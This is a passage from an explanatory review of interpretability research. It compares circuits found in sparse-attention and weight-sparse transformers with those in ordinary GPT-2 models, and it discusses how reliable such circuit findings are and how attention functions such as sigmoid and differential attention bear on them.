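The circuits have fewer connections partly because a closed connection can't belong to a circuit. The sparse models have roughly 450 and 230 times fewer open connections than the originals, though their circuits shrank by less than that. The number of heads is better evidence because training doesn't directly penalize the number of heads, although a head with all its gates closed on a prompt also drops out automatically. It is more surprising that so few connections are enough for nearly the same loss. Much of the attention in the original models must have been unnecessary, at least after retraining.

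In the copying example, the prompt gives 18 letters and then repeats all but the last, which the model has to supply. The original GPT-2 needed 61 of its 144 heads. The sparse model needed nine, and their maps are cleaner, with each token attending to one earlier position at a fixed distance. Draye and colleagues identify these as induction heads. But every repeated letter in this prompt is equally far from its first occurrence, so a head that always attends to the position that far back, regardless of the letters, would produce the same map. Testing the heads on strings of different lengths would distinguish induction heads from fixed-distance heads.

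In the clearest case, a toy one, Draye and colleagues trained two transformers, each with four layers and one head per layer, to add two-digit numbers. The ordinary model spread information about each digit over all the positions. In the sparse model, the first layer connected each digit of the answer to the digits that had to be added, and the second attended to the carried 1 only when there was one. A person can follow the sparse model's method of addition from its attention maps.

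### How GPT-2 gets from "large" to "small"

Draye and colleagues also drew an attribution graph for the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is" followed by an opening quotation mark. The model should continue with "small". Most features in the graph fall into four groups: those that respond to opposition, those that respond to size, those that respond to text inside quotation marks, and those that contain the answer. Arrows run directly from the size features at the position of "large" to "small".

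In the original GPT-2, more than forty heads are needed to account for 80 per cent of this effect, compared with five in the sparse model. All five attend from the final position to "large". The researchers traced these heads' queries mainly to the quotation-mark features at the final position, and their keys to features for both size and opposition. So the vector at "large" already reflects the request for an opposite. The five heads move this information to the final position, and their matrices turn "large" into "small" in the process.

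Without sparse attention, the same analysis produces a much more complicated graph. Computing how the heads contribute to one graph took several hours for the original model but several minutes for the sparse one, because the computation can skip closed connections. Both graphs are inexact because the transcoder only approximates the feedforward layers. The account of the five heads is also based on attribution scores, and switching those heads off would be a stronger test.

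### A simpler circuit, but of a different model

A circuit in the sparse model doesn't necessarily explain the original. Draye and colleagues ranked the heads of the original and sparse GPT-2 models by importance on the name and year tasks and found that 40 to 50 per cent of the top heads were the same. Only 5 to 10 per cent of individual connections overlapped, compared with 2 to 5 per cent for randomly matched heads. Draye and colleagues accept this because they aim to reorganise the computation into a simpler form. The circuits are therefore useful to someone running the sparse model, but someone studying the original GPT-2 would have to check each finding in that model.

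The computation may also have moved somewhere harder to see. Suppose eight tokens late in a text all need information from the same eight early tokens. Linking them directly takes 64 connections. If a token in between first collects the information and the late tokens read it from there, 16 are enough. Draye and colleagues penalise open connections within each layer, which favours the second arrangement, where one vector holds a mixture of eight tokens. The earlier method, SPARTAN by Lei and colleagues, penalises paths from one token to another across all the layers, and there are 64 of these with direct links but 80 in the second arrangement. Counting paths in the sparse GPT-2 would show whether its simpler maps come with more mixing.

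Feedforward layers could also take over work, since the extra training adjusted them too, and the comparison would not show this because it counts only heads and connections. Barez and colleagues describe a similar problem in an earlier design, which made the neurons in a feedforward layer compete so that each would respond to a single concept. Many did, but the suppressed neurons still held mixtures of concepts at low strength, and the normalisation step that followed could amplify those mixtures again.

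The main experiments also used short texts, where attention has few tokens to choose from. In a preliminary test, Draye and colleagues trained a sparse and an ordinary version of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with a context of 8,192 tokens. The sparse version kept about 0.4 per cent of its connections and retrieved facts about as well as the ordinary one (91.9 against 91.8 per cent on one test, 92.2 against 92.5 on another). This suggests that the method doesn't harm retrieval at that length. They traced circuits only in the models trained on short texts, so they didn't test whether sparsity makes circuits easier to find in the long-context model.

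### Why this is compatible with the results on input words

Meister and colleagues found that sparse attention was no better than dense attention at showing which input words matter. This can be true even if sparse attention makes circuits smaller, because a circuit consists of connections between vectors inside the model, and those vectors mix information from several words.

In the prompt about "large", the five heads at the final position put their weight on "large" and almost none on "opposite". Deleting "opposite" would surely still change the answer, because its information has already reached the vector at "large". The maps of these heads therefore show correctly where the heads read from, but they would be wrong as a ranking of the words by importance. The attribution graph shows how the information about "opposite" reached "large". Similarly, in Meister and colleagues' study, sparse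 weights matched the internal vectors better than they matched the words.

Tracing a circuit links a layer's vectors back to the input words by following connections through the earlier layers. Sparse attention makes this practical because there are fewer connections to follow, but a single attention map still isn't a list of the important words.

### Removing parameters instead of connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest parameters in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one parameter in a thousand is nonzero. These zeros are the same for every text, unlike the gates of Draye and colleagues, which open and close depending on the tokens.

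On 20 simple programming tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with a similar loss. This figure isn't comparable with those for sparse attention, because here a connection is a single parameter that links, for example, a neuron to one entry of a token's vector. Gao and colleagues also tested their circuits more thoroughly, checking whether each was sufficient (it can do the task alone) and necessary (the model fails without it). Preserving 90 per cent of a preference shows only that a circuit is nearly sufficient.

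A circuit with nine connections determines whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects opening quotation marks, and another indicates whether each is single or double. A head in a later layer uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value, so the final token attends to the opening mark and copies its type.

Gao and colleagues caution that "circuit size is only a proxy for interpretability", and spent about a day on each of three circuits to check that they understood them. Their best evidence comes from a circuit that decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One head scores all tokens almost equally, so it averages its values over the whole text. Those values mark the opening brackets, so the average represents the depth of nesting. A second head attends to a sink unless that average is high enough, which turns the depth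 into a yes-or-no decision.

If this explanation is right, the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one, because two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 among ten tokens but only 0.02 among 100. The model did fail on long lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

The averaging head's attention map is about as dispersed as softmax can produce, yet its role is clear, so a head can be understood without a sparse map. Draye and colleagues' penalty would count every token that such a head attends to, and might push a model towards another way of counting brackets that is no easier to follow.

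Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. By contrast, Draye and colleagues sparsified a model with 7 billion parameters in two weeks on one processor. To study ordinary models, Gao and colleagues trained sparse ones alongside them, with "bridges" that translate between their internal vectors. When they changed the type of quotation mark recorded in a sparse model and translated that change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a string with the wrong mark. This begins to address the problem that a sparse model may work differently from the one it is meant to explain, though Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary.

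Barez and colleagues judge both approaches favourably but treat interpretability as a matter of degree. They name unstable training and scale as the main limitations of weight-sparse models. For sparse attention, they name the need to fine-tune a trained model, which is a practical inconvenience and a smaller concern than the change in how the model computes. Florent Draye co-wrote the survey, so this isn't an independent assessment. Elsewhere in the survey, Barez and colleagues ask for evidence that a method's results are stable and that people understand them, which a count of heads can't provide.

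### Circuits under other attention functions

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a circuit study of a language model trained with differential or sigmoid attention. The nearest evidence for differential attention is the example in which Kong and colleagues' model gave the repeated name a negative weight. In GPT-2's circuit for the same task, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* lists "negative name-movers", whole heads that make the name they attend to a less likely answer. A differential model might need fewer such heads if a single head can add one name and subtract another. Patching the negative weights would show whether the answer depends on them. The head roles that Correia and colleagues found in entmax models need the same kind of test.

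Induction, at least, doesn't seem to require softmax. Varre and colleagues trained two-layer models to complete repeated pairs, and the models solved the task with softmax, with sigmoid attention, and with linear attention, which uses the scores without an exponential. The researchers did not trace how the two layers work together, so the models may use different circuits.

Kang, Thukral and Kim (2026), in *Attention Function as an Intrinsic Inductive Bias*, trained versions of GPT-2 in which 0, 3, 6, 9 or all 12 heads in each layer used sigmoid attention and the rest used softmax. On web text like the training data, perplexity was 21.3 with softmax alone and 21.8 with sigmoid alone. The differences were much larger on text unlike the training data. Sigmoid had lower perplexity on physics and mathematics papers (76.9 against 105.0), and softmax had lower perplexity on tweets (133.7 against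 152.9).

The sigmoid heads became sharper as their number grew, and their entropy fell most when they replaced the last softmax heads. The softmax heads changed less. Kang and colleagues describe this as a division of labour between the two kinds of head. However, comparing two heads' entropies doesn't show whether they do the same job.
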